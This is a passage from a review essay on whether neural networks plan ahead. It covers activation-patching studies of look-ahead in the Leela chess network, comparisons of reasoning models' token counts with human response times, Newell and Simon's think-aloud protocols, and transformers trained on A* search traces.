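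Information about the rook move has to get from h4 to g6 to affect the choice of the knight move. In a transformer, attention heads move information between squares. Each of Leela's 360 heads has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, which determine how much information passes between them. In one head in layer 12, the weight from the third move's square to the first move's was often especially large. Setting that single weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

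Other heads mostly connect squares that a particular piece could move between, such as squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues used these heads, on puzzles that continue beyond the third move, to test whether the network takes account of what a piece could do after that move. If the third move brought a rook to h4, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to the square the rook had come from. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

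Finally, a probe used the activations and the square of the first move to predict where the third move would end. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Information about the third move is therefore in the activations, not just worked out by the probe from the board.

This is strong evidence that information about a later move affects the current one, but weaker evidence that the network works through the moves in order, as a person might. A network that had learned to recognize a common type of sacrifice could also mark the square where the follow-up lands and pass that information to the square of the first move. A search also has to consider the opponent's reply, but patching the square of that reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter, or that hiding the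 opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

A chess player thinking ahead represents later moves, but also compares different lines of play and searches for longer in some positions than in others. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network does either of the last two.

Cruz first looked for moves further ahead in the same network, using 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. Accuracy for the seventh move was low but still higher than for a random network. Seven moves therefore seems to be near the limit. The layer 12 head also carried information back from the fifth move's square in some puzzles.

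How much each future square mattered depended on the type of sequence. The layer 12 head was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves ended on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. The same kinds of pattern mattered both at the start of a solution and later, so the network seems to have learned something more general than individual tricks, but less general than a search that treats all moves alike. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

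The selection of puzzles may also make the layer 12 head look more important than it usually is. The first two moves ended on the same square in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept, compared with 47% before filtering. Evidence about one head can mislead. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (Litman, 2026), a head in Maia-3 first seemed to detect knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, but further tests showed that it mainly lowers the scores of pointless knight moves.

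Cruz studied alternative lines using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Suppose one line begins with a knight move and the other with a bishop move. Patching the square of the follow-up move in the bishop line often made the knight move more likely. The network therefore seems to hold information about both lines at once, and each first move's score depends partly on what would come after it.

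This doesn't require the network to compare the lines before the output. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the bishop move's score makes the knight move more likely. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports further signs that the comparison happens late. The researchers broke down a newer Leela network's activations into features, such as one that marks squares an enemy rook defends. For each of the network's top two moves, they found the 100 features that most influenced its probability. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, or about 13 shared features. Features also influenced others in the same move's set much more than those in the other move's set. This suggests that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel and then plays the one with the highest score. Unlike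 the four-in-a-row model's best-first search, such a process doesn't use the result of examining one line to choose which line to examine next.

### Finding a move without playing it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether Leela's network always plays the moves that look-ahead finds. They applied the network's move head to the activations after each layer to see which move it would have chosen if the remaining layers had contributed nothing. Playing strength rose from a rating of 1082 after layer 10 to 2268 for the whole network. In some puzzles, an earlier layer gave the winning move the highest probability, but the final output did not.

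The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to choose the player's later moves correctly when given those positions. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead of the winning one. Nearly half ended in checkmate.

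An earlier layer could have picked the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect. Zeroing the same single weight in the layer 12 head again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one checkmate puzzle, this cut the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes predicted the third move's square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles seems to work much as it does in solved ones, but the last layers favour another move.

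Those layers increasingly favoured safe moves. To test whether this caused the mistakes, the researchers found a direction in the activations that strengthens the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activations at layer 13 the opposite way, and the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

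This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. The 71.7% may be too high an estimate of how often this preference alone makes the network discard a solution it has found, because the intervention also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Making a network more aggressive will help with puzzles full of sacrifices whether or not look-ahead has already found the answer. Stronger evidence is that in 63% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last component of the last layer.

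Sandmann and colleagues think Leela makes these mistakes because it learned from ordinary games that safe moves are usually better and applied this to positions where it isn't true. The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes. In their tests, the search that generates Leela's training data gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits on these positions, so training on them would have favoured the right answer.

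A network can therefore have an algorithm without acting on its result. In the forgotten puzzles, the network found a checkmate two moves ahead but didn't play it, so observing only its moves or only its look-ahead could be misleading. Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in which a queen move gave immediate checkmate, but the network preferred a pawn capture by 36% to 29%. Removing one of White's own pawns, seemingly unrelated to the checkmate, raised the queen move to 92%. They attribute the original choice to features that gave defence too much weight.

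### A search that varies in length

The network runs all 15 layers in every position, so none of this shows a search whose length varies with the problem. The layer at which the right move first ranks highest does vary, and is the network's closest equivalent to a thinking time. Harder puzzles depended more on the last few layers, where solve rates rose up to 24.8 times as fast as in the middle ones. But the network continues even after the right move ranks highest, and in the forgotten puzzles the later layers replaced a winning move. The four-in-a-row model would have stopped once it had proved a win.

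The complete Leela program has a variable-length search, but it runs outside the network, as in Allie. With enough search, the program recovered the solutions to the forgotten puzzles.

### Networks that imitate people

Leela is trained to play well, so networks trained to predict human play may not share its look-ahead. A network that imitates beginners gains less from finding a hidden checkmate, because beginners often miss it. But a single network that covers all skill levels must also predict strong players, so look-ahead could still improve its predictions. Two recent studies of Maia come close, but no published study appears to have tested whether Maia or Allie represents future moves, as Jenner and colleagues did for Leela, or to have traced a predicted thinking time to the activations that produce it.

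*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) studied Maia-2, which takes the players' ratings as an input, in positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, averaged about 96% accuracy, with little difference between settings. Retraining only the output layer to choose the best move, separately for each of 71 concepts, raised the share of best moves at the lowest settings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

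As in the forgotten puzzles, the network held useful information that didn't determine its move. But the new output layers had learned to find the best move, so their success shows only that the activations contained enough information for them to find it, not that the original network had worked it out. In addition, the concepts describe the current board, and Jiao and colleagues leave planning over several moves to future work.

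*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports that Maia-3 relies on deeper layers when its rating setting is higher. The paper measures how much removing each attention head in turn changes the score of a fork. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth of the important heads increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers out of eight. The paper compares this to the deeper planning of experienced four-in-a-row players, but using deeper layers is not the same as planning more moves ahead. If deeper layers meant looking further ahead, the shift should be larger for a checkmate in three moves than for a checkmate in one, but the two did not clearly differ.

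Researchers already have the tools for a more direct test. According to Monroe and colleagues, Maia-3 and a recent Leela network share a design with separate activations for each square, so activation patching should also work on Maia-3. Maia-3 comes in three sizes, and the smallest could replace the weaker network used to choose altered boards. Dziwniel and Lu built a network on the same design, with a time head that draws on all 64 squares. The network's weights are public, and so far they have reported interventions only on its time inputs.

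The experiment could use the pairs of nearly identical positions described earlier, where a pawn capture is safe in one position and loses to a rook sacrifice in the other. Suppose people take 12 seconds on the dangerous position and 5 on the safe one, and the network predicts both times correctly when given the same ratings, clocks and recent tempo. Researchers could run the network on the dangerous position but replace the activations for the square of the sacrifice with those from the safe position. If the predicted time fell from 12 seconds towards 5, the time head would depend on information in that square's activations. If the pawn capture became more likely but the predicted time stayed at 12, only the move head would depend on that information.

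The predicted time might still fall simply because hiding the sacrifice makes the network more certain that people will take the pawn, and the time head responds only to that certainty. To test this, researchers would need a second intervention that makes the capture just as likely without intervening on the squares of future moves. If hiding the sacrifice shortened the predicted time more than the second intervention did, uncertainty about the move couldn't explain the difference.

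Tests should also include positions where the network's most likely move is wrong. A person may see a promising sacrifice, spend a minute on it and then play something safe. A network that predicted both the long pause and the safe move could be using look-ahead to predict the time but not the move, and a test limited to correctly solved puzzles would miss this.

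## Reasoning models: length of written reasoning and human response times

Unlike a chess network, which does about the same amount of computation for every position, a reasoning model does more for some problems than for others. It is a language model that writes a chain of thought before its final answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes another forward pass, so a model that writes 400 tokens for one problem and 50 for another does roughly eight times as many passes for the first. The length of the text is therefore a by-product of reaching the answer, as Pylyshyn wanted a response time to be, rather than the output of a separate prediction head.

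Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. It doesn't reward them for taking as long as a person would, so any match with human response times isn't learned directly from those times, as it is in Allie. But the models first learned from text that people wrote, and people may write longer solutions to harder problems.

Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues reported such a match in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), first for four kinds of reasoning and then for seven tasks in the version published in *PNAS*. They gave people and models the same problems and compared the people's response times with the number of tokens the models produced. They counted tokens because a model's running time, like Centaur's, depends mostly on the hardware. The table describes the tasks. Its figures come from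 two later studies that reused them, Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) and, for the coloured grids, Han-yu Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026).

| Task | Problems | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60 people for both kinds of arithmetic |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 people |
| Judging logical consistency | 20 | 84 people |
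| Relational reasoning (A is above B, B is above C) | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuitive judgements about short stories | 144 | 58 people |
| ARC (finding the rule that changes one coloured grid into another) | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) compares the number of tokens a model produces with the time people take on the same problems. Its main model was DeepSeek-R1, and five others gave similar results. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation, and ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. Each human time was averaged over only the people who solved the problem, so quick wrong guesses couldn't have produced the match.

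Across the seven task averages, the correlation between human response times and model token counts was 0.97. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on seven points from very different tasks. An ARC answer is a whole grid, which a person has to fill in square by square, so ARC would take longer than a sum even for someone who saw the answer at once. The correlations within tasks are better evidence that the same problems are hard for models and people.

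### Problems with no calculation to follow

Long problems take longer to read, and a model may write more about them just because there is more to restate. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, controlled for this in a task where people choose the better explanation of a short story. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, rather than that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

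Arthur tested 120 people on 160 such items, with each person seeing 40. Item length had a correlation of 0.67 with average response time, so controlling for it mattered. With length held constant, the correlations between token counts and response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. They hardly changed when Arthur counted only correct answers. The best model accounted for about 35% of the variation that any model could have predicted, given the noise in the human response times.

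These correlations came from single runs. Arthur also ran three models many times, with some randomness in their choice of words, and averaged the token counts for each item. For one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, averaging over 25 runs raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. The length of a single chain of thought is partly random, as is one person's response time.

Arthur argues that these items are a stricter test than syllogisms, because a model may be able to judge a syllogism's difficulty from its form alone. But a model could still write more whenever two explanations seem about equally plausible. The match with human response times would then reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer, which also predicts those times in models that write no reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's correlation of 0.33 was not significantly higher than the 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model told to think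 step by step. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that training a model to reason improves the match.

Davidson used judgements that have no correct answer. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one in each pair more likely to break a policy on hate speech. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson varied how offensive the language in each post was, which made some pairs harder to judge. When both posts contained the same kind of offensive term, or neither contained any, people took 31% longer than for other pairs, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more tokens. Because Davidson assigned the terms at random, this similarity must have caused the extra time and tokens.

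The size of the correlation depended on how Davidson grouped the decisions.

| Averages taken over decisions with the same | Groups | Correlation for the six models | Highest possible, given noise in human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no averaging) | 27,071 | 0.15–0.19 | |
| Terms, topics and users | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Terms and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Terms | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

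A single response time includes reading, distraction and reaching for the mouse, and averaging removes much of that noise. Averaging doesn't create the match between token counts and response times, because grouping the pairs at random left the correlations at 0.14 to 0.19. Evidently, the same kinds of comparison are hard for models and people. But a model's token count is a poor predictor of how long one person will take over one pair.

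In a sample of 200 summaries of one model's reasoning, those for pairs with the same kind of term more often mentioned the posts' topics (95% compared with 78%), replies and likes. This resembles the priority heuristic, in which people consult a second attribute only if the first doesn't settle the choice. If the summaries are accurate, the heuristic could explain the extra tokens. Evidence accumulation would also predict the longer human times. The models wrote most on pairs where their choice was least likely to agree with the person's, which fits either account.

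### Making models write more or less

A correlation can't establish that a model needs its longer chains of thought. In a letter to *PNAS*, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote, and in one condition removed its chain of thought altogether. Its accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people took longer to add the two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models have learned from their training examples to write more about problems that look hard, whether or not the extra text helps.

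The accuracy result seriously undermines the view that every token is a necessary step. If a model can answer equally well without writing anything, it doesn't need its usual chain of thought to reach the answer. This may be partly because the problems are too easy for current models. The reasoning models in de Varda and colleagues' data solved every arithmetic problem, so longer reasoning couldn't improve their accuracy. Harder problems would be a fairer test of whether the text is useful, but the match with human response times was found on these easy ones too.

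Hu and Wang asked whether the match between reasoning length and human response times depends on how much a model writes. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six of the seven tasks, leaving out ARC, with each model's reasoning effort set to low, medium and high. The correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and stayed nearly the same at every setting. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high.

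This doesn't show that the match is robust, because the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the models used about as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, and the changes on other tasks were small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang had warned in advance that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative in this case. They conclude that the setting works as an upper limit and that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens. That is a reasonable account of the setting, but the experiment couldn't show what would happen to the match if a model wrote three times as much. The statistical tests for an effect of effort were also inconclusive.

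Their comparison of arithmetic problems is more useful. They compared addition with subtraction, problems with and without a carry, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. They did this separately for problems written in digits and in words, in both models, which gives 16 comparisons at each of three effort settings. The models used more tokens on the harder problems in 47 of the 48 comparisons. This answers part of Vankov and colleagues' objection, since the lengths do follow the difficulty of the problem, though some of the differences were tiny.

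Carrying produced the closest resemblance between human response times and the length of a model's reasoning. Problems with a carry slowed people significantly when they were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote significantly more for carry problems in digits. Hu and Wang take this as a sign that the model tracks small differences in how difficult people find the problems. But they don't report testing whether the effect differed between formats, and it could be the same size in both even if it was significant in only one. When the two models were analyzed together, even the effect in digits was not significant.

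Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to reproduce chains of thought written by a "teacher", provides a better test of whether models have merely learned to write at length. If copying long solutions to hard problems were enough, students should match human response times about as well as their teachers. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared 14 models and found that the average correlation with human times was 0.64 for teachers and 0.34 for students. The students matched human times less well than they had before distillation, so their size or initial ability can't explain the drop. Something in the teachers' training, probably the reward for correct answers, relates the length of their reasoning to difficulty in a way that copying doesn't preserve.

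### What a token count measures

The number of tokens a model writes measures how many forward passes it ran, but not whether those passes were useful. They clearly were in *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026). As the logic problems grew, the accuracy of ordinary models that had to answer directly soon fell to chance or to zero, while reasoning models stayed nearly perfect and wrote more. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that accuracy rises along the chain of thought. Some chains go from a right answer to a wrong one, much as Leela's last layers sometimes discard a winning move.

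*Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that the overhead from putting reasoning into words varies about ninefold between models. But if one model writes 50 tokens for an easy problem and 100 for a hard one, and another writes 450 and 900, their token counts correlate equally well with human response times. Wordiness distorts the correlation only if it varies from problem to problem, for example if a model checks its answer three times whenever a question mentions probability.

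If the number of tokens a model writes is a tally of the steps a problem needs, a model that writes 300 tokens for one problem and 500 for an unrelated one should write about 800 for both together. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten models on 250 pairs of mathematics problems. Most of the models wrote more for harder single problems, but none came close enough to the expected sum on the pairs. The token count is therefore not a simple tally of necessary steps, even when it rises with difficulty.

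Models can also compute part of an answer in their activations without writing it down, so a short chain of thought doesn't always mean little computation. Token counts, like response times, are therefore more useful for comparing similar problems than as absolute measures.

### Success and failure on the same problem

All the correlations so far compare different problems. Two systems can correlate perfectly across problems and still behave in opposite ways on any one of them. In the invented example below, people and a model each make many attempts at three puzzles, and half of the attempts at each puzzle succeed.

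| Puzzle | People, successes | People, failures | People, average | Model, successes | Model, failures | Model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 s | 8 s | 10 s | 80 tokens | 120 tokens | 100 tokens |
| B | 24 s | 16 s | 20 s | 160 tokens | 240 tokens | 200 tokens |
| C | 48 s | 32 s | 40 s | 320 tokens | 480 tokens | 400 tokens |

The averages rise in the same proportion, so the correlation across puzzles is 1. But on every puzzle, people spend 50% longer when they succeed than when they fail, while the model writes 50% more when it fails. People who fail seem to give up early, whereas the model keeps writing without making progress.

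Across puzzles, difficulty alone can make the length of a model's reasoning agree with human response times, because almost any system needs more work for a harder puzzle. Difficulty can't explain why one attempt at the same puzzle lasts longer than another. That variation depends more on how the person or model decides whether to continue, so comparing attempts at the same puzzle is more informative about how each allocates effort.

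Combining times from different puzzles would be misleading, as it was with Howard's chess moves. If people solved nine of ten attempts at puzzle A and one of ten at puzzle C, with the times in the table, their successes would average 15.6 seconds and their failures 29.6, so success would look faster even though it takes longer than failure on both puzzles.

Han-yu Wang made the comparison within problems, using de Varda and colleagues' data for six reasoning models and three tasks. On ARC, the usual match across puzzles was present but weak, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for the five models Wang could compare. Wang then estimated how attempts at the same problem differed depending on whether they succeeded. Converted from logarithms, the estimates are:

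| Task | People: successful attempts compared with failed ones | Models: successful attempts compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| Intuitive judgements | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On ARC, people and models differ in the same way as in the invented example, and the difference on intuitive judgements is in the same direction. Relational reasoning doesn't fit this pattern. Wang also analyzed people and models together on that task, and the models' successful attempts came out shorter than their failures. But the joint analysis assumes that a problem lengthens everyone's attempts in the same proportion, and it estimates that proportion mostly from the human attempts, which are far more numerous. If some problems are hard for models but not for people, the long, failed chains of thought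 they produce will look like an effect of failure. The separate estimates in the table avoid this, but each model made only five to eight errors on the task, too few to be conclusive.

Even the ARC result is somewhat indirect. Wang had only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so the models' figure comes from comparing different models, and a puzzle that is unusually hard for one model may make it both write more and fail. The human data don't identify who made each attempt. Careful people take longer and solve more puzzles, which would make successful attempts longer on average even if nobody gave up.

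Some of the extra human time also goes into drawing the answer. Among failed ARC attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. When Wang controlled for the number of edits, the relation between success and time weakened by about half. Wang sees the edits as a sign that people stayed engaged with the puzzle. People with the right idea may also have made more edits because they filled in the whole grid, while others submitted it unfinished.

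The models' written reasoning helps somewhat in interpreting their failures. On ARC, failed chains of thought contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful ones of the same length. On relational reasoning, failed chains were more repetitive. The additional text in a failed attempt may therefore contribute less to the solution than the text before it, although a model might also express doubt while it is still searching.

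Wang uses the value of computation to explain the contrast. A person weighs the chance of solving the puzzle against the time and effort of continuing, and may reasonably stop. A model whose training rewards long responses, or barely penalizes them, may continue after the chance of improvement has become small. To test this, Wang proposes giving the same model many attempts at each problem with randomly assigned token limits. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, continuing is a sensible policy that sometimes produces long failures, but if accuracy levels off while the text keeps growing, the model is continuing for too long.

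### Similar problems or similar processes

The match between the number of tokens models write and the time people take may mean that people and models reason alike, or only that they face the same problems. In another letter to *PNAS*, which Hu and Wang discuss, Marin Dujmović compared people and reasoning models to a bird and a car. Both take longer to reach a distant town because it is farther away, which doesn't show that they move in the same way. De Varda and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that people and models use the same algorithm. In their view, both adapt their effort to the task, and the agreement is a regularity that needs explaining.

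Most of the evidence could arise even if reasoning models and people used different processes. Adding three numbers takes two additions for a person, a reasoning model or a pocket calculator, so taking longer to add three numbers than two can't distinguish between them. The same applies to Davidson's pairs of posts, since nearly any method of comparing two things has more difficulty when they are closely matched.

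The carry is slightly more specific evidence, because which sums need one depends on the number base. Adding 8 and 2, for example, requires a carry in decimal but not in binary. A model that writes more for decimal carries is probably working with decimal digits, as people do. This similarity in process is real but modest, and it may come from the way people write numbers in the models' training text. The effect of carries was also significant only in the larger model.

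The shared difficulty of the problems is therefore the better explanation for now. It accounts for the agreement across problems without requiring people and models to continue or give up in the same way, and Wang's results on ARC suggest that they don't. A stronger case for similar processes would need agreement that wouldn't appear in every solver just because a problem is hard. For example, across repeated attempts at one puzzle, a model might take longer when it tries the same wrong rule that delays people. The steps it writes might show whether it tried that rule, which the total number of tokens can't.

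## Partial solutions: think-aloud records and networks trained on search traces

Long before language models wrote out their steps, psychologists recorded people's steps by asking them to think aloud. In the 1960s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first computer programs meant to model human thinking, used puzzles like this one, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5:

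```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
  ROBERT
```

Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, an article based on the last chapter of their 1972 book of the same name, point out that there are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Testing five a minute would take about a month, but many people solve the puzzle within ten minutes. They can do so because some columns leave little choice. Counting columns from the right:

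1. In column 1, 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries.
2. In column 2, L + L + 1 is odd, so R is odd.
3. In column 5, adding E to O gives O again, so E is either 0 with no carry coming in or 9 with a carry. T is already 0, so E is 9.
4. In column 6, 5 + G + 1 = R. R is odd, above 5 and not 9, so R is 7 and G is 1.
5. In column 3, A + A must end in 9, which requires a carry from column 2. A is therefore 4, and L is 8 rather than 3.
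6. The digits 2, 3 and 6 remain, and column 4 works only if N is 6 and B is 3. O is then 2.

Simon and Newell report that people who solve the puzzle fill in the digits in roughly this order. They took this as evidence that people work one step at a time with a small short-term memory, because the method requires few guesses and little remembering. But the order comes mostly from the sum. A computer with plenty of memory would fill in the digits in the same order if programmed to start with the most constrained column. Simon and Newell made a similar point when they wrote that the better a solver adapts to a problem, the less its behaviour reveals about the solver.

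### Coding a spoken record

Spoken records contain more than the order of the digits. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) describes how researchers analyze them, using a session with Subject 3 as an example. The experimenter told Subject 3 to say whatever came to mind, however trivial, and said "please talk" whenever the person fell silent. The researchers then split the transcript into short phrases and coded them as states and operators. A state is everything the person knows about the puzzle at one moment, for example that T is 0 and R is odd. An operator is a step that adds to this knowledge, such as working through a column.

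| Subject 3's words | Coded step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "each D is 5, therefore, T is zero" | Work through column 1 | T is 0, carry 1 |
| "do I have any other T's? No." | Look for another column with a T | There is none |
| "2 L's equal an R", "I'm carrying a 1" | Work through column 2 | R is odd |
| "any two numbers added together has to be an even number" | Work through column 2 again | R is odd |

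The last stage is to write rules that would produce these steps. Each rule names a condition and an action. Waterman and Newell give four as an illustration:

- If you know a letter's value, find a column containing that letter and work through it.
- If you have inferred a digit for a letter, check that the digit is allowed.
- If several letters are still unknown, choose one to find.
- If you are trying to find a letter, work through a column that contains it.

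Applying these rules from D = 5 produces the same steps Subject 3 took: concluding that T is 0, searching unsuccessfully for another T, choosing R and concluding that it is odd. Reproducing the second visit to column 2 would require more rules. Simon and Newell wrote that step-by-step search of this general kind accounted for most of the behaviour they observed in the three tasks they studied most closely: these puzzles, chess and proofs in logic.

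That is weaker support than it may seem, because the researchers worked out the rules from the records they were explaining. Adding a rule for the second visit to column 2 would improve the match whether or not Subject 3 had such a rule. The support would be stronger if rules worked out from one puzzle predicted what the same person said during the next.

A solver's mistakes are more informative than the order in which the solver finds the right digits. Later in the session, Subject 3 said that "it's the L's that will have to be 3's". This fits R = 7, since 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, but L is 8. A model that always chose the right digit would reach the same answer as a successful solver, but would never assign 3 to L.

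Spoken records can also distinguish between ways of searching. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud, and found that they followed one line of play until they could judge the result, then returned to the position on the board and started another. The best-first search in the four-in-a-row model switches between unfinished lines instead. Simon and Newell note that best-first search can be more efficient, and suggest that people avoid it because they would have to remember too many unfinished lines. The two searches may well end in the same move, so the spoken record is much better evidence than the move of how a player searched.

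Coding a record takes a long time, and the coder may interpret an ambiguous phrase to fit a favourite theory. Waterman and Newell therefore wrote a program to do part of the coding by fixed rules, but it could not handle many of Subject 3's more complicated sentences. Language models now do this much better. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) analyzes nearly 5,000 spoken records of people playing the Game of 24, which involves combining given numbers to make 24. Language models turned each record into a graph of the steps the person tried, and agreed with human coders almost as well as human coders agree with each other.

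### Whether spoken reports are reliable

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out when researchers should trust such records. People can report what they are currently attending to, because it is already in short-term memory. Their reports become unreliable when a question requires them to infer something they never attended to. Someone who says "T is zero" is reporting a current thought. Their answer to "Why did you start with that column?" may be an inference, since they may have started there without considering a reason.

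The best-known challenge is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People may not notice something that influenced them, or may notice it without realizing that it affected them. For example, someone might choose the item on the right of a display because of its position, but sincerely say they chose it for its quality. Critics later reanalyzed one of Nisbett's experiments and found clear evidence that people did have some access.

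The two papers disagree less about thinking aloud than Hurlburt (1990) suggests in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* by treating them as typical of a polarized debate. Nisbett and Wilson were mainly concerned with people's explanations of their behaviour. Subject 3 reported partial results, and the researchers supplied the explanation. Even if Subject 3 could not have stated any of the four rules, the remark about T would still be good evidence that Subject 3 had worked out T by then.

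Talking may also change the process, as opening boxes to look up information may. In an experiment with four tasks, thinking aloud changed people's accuracy in two of them, simple addition and choosing between gambles, and generally made them slower. People's reports afterwards contained substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four. The result for addition matters here because the letter puzzle consists largely of addition. These results also mean that researchers should not treat response times recorded while people are talking as ordinary ones. They could time one group working silently and record another thinking aloud, then check whether both made the same mistakes.

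### Training networks to write out a search

Researchers can choose the steps they want a network to write and train it to write them, whereas with people they have to infer the steps from an incomplete record. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers to write out the steps of A\*, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a maze. A\* keeps a list of squares it could examine next and starts with the one that has the lowest total of moves needed to reach it plus estimated moves left. The estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls.

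The table shows the complete search of a three-by-three maze, from square (0, 2) to square (1, 0). "Create" means A\* adds a square to the list, and "close" means it examines the square. The last two numbers are the moves so far and the estimated moves left.

| Written step | Meaning |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | List the start, at least 3 moves from the goal |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Examine the start |
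| create 0 1 c1 c2 | List its only open neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Examine that square |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | List one way forward |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | List another that looks equally good |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Examine the first of the two |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | List the goal, 3 moves from the start |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Reach the goal |

The network then writes the path: (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). The record of search steps before the path is called a trace. For comparison, Lehnert and colleagues trained other networks to write only the path.

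Networks trained on traces found the shortest path more often, even with a tenth as many training examples. They reproduced A\*'s trace and path exactly on more than 90% of test mazes, even though the traces could be thousands of tokens long. The gains were smaller on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. A network with 45 million weights found the best solution to 86.8% of puzzles when trained on solutions alone and 90.8% when trained with traces. Lehnert and colleagues then had the trace-writing network solve the training puzzles several times, kept its shortest successful traces and trained it further on those. After three rounds, the network, called Searchformer, found the best solution to 93.7% of puzzles. Its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than A\*'s, so it no longer exactly followed the procedure it had first learned to copy.

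In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a network on searches that include mistakes. Their task was Countdown, a more general version of the Game of 24. To make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, for instance, one can subtract 36 + 44 = 80 from 74 + 24 = 98. A trace for the same puzzle computes 74 − 44 = 30, reaches several dead ends, then returns to the 30 and solves the puzzle with 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

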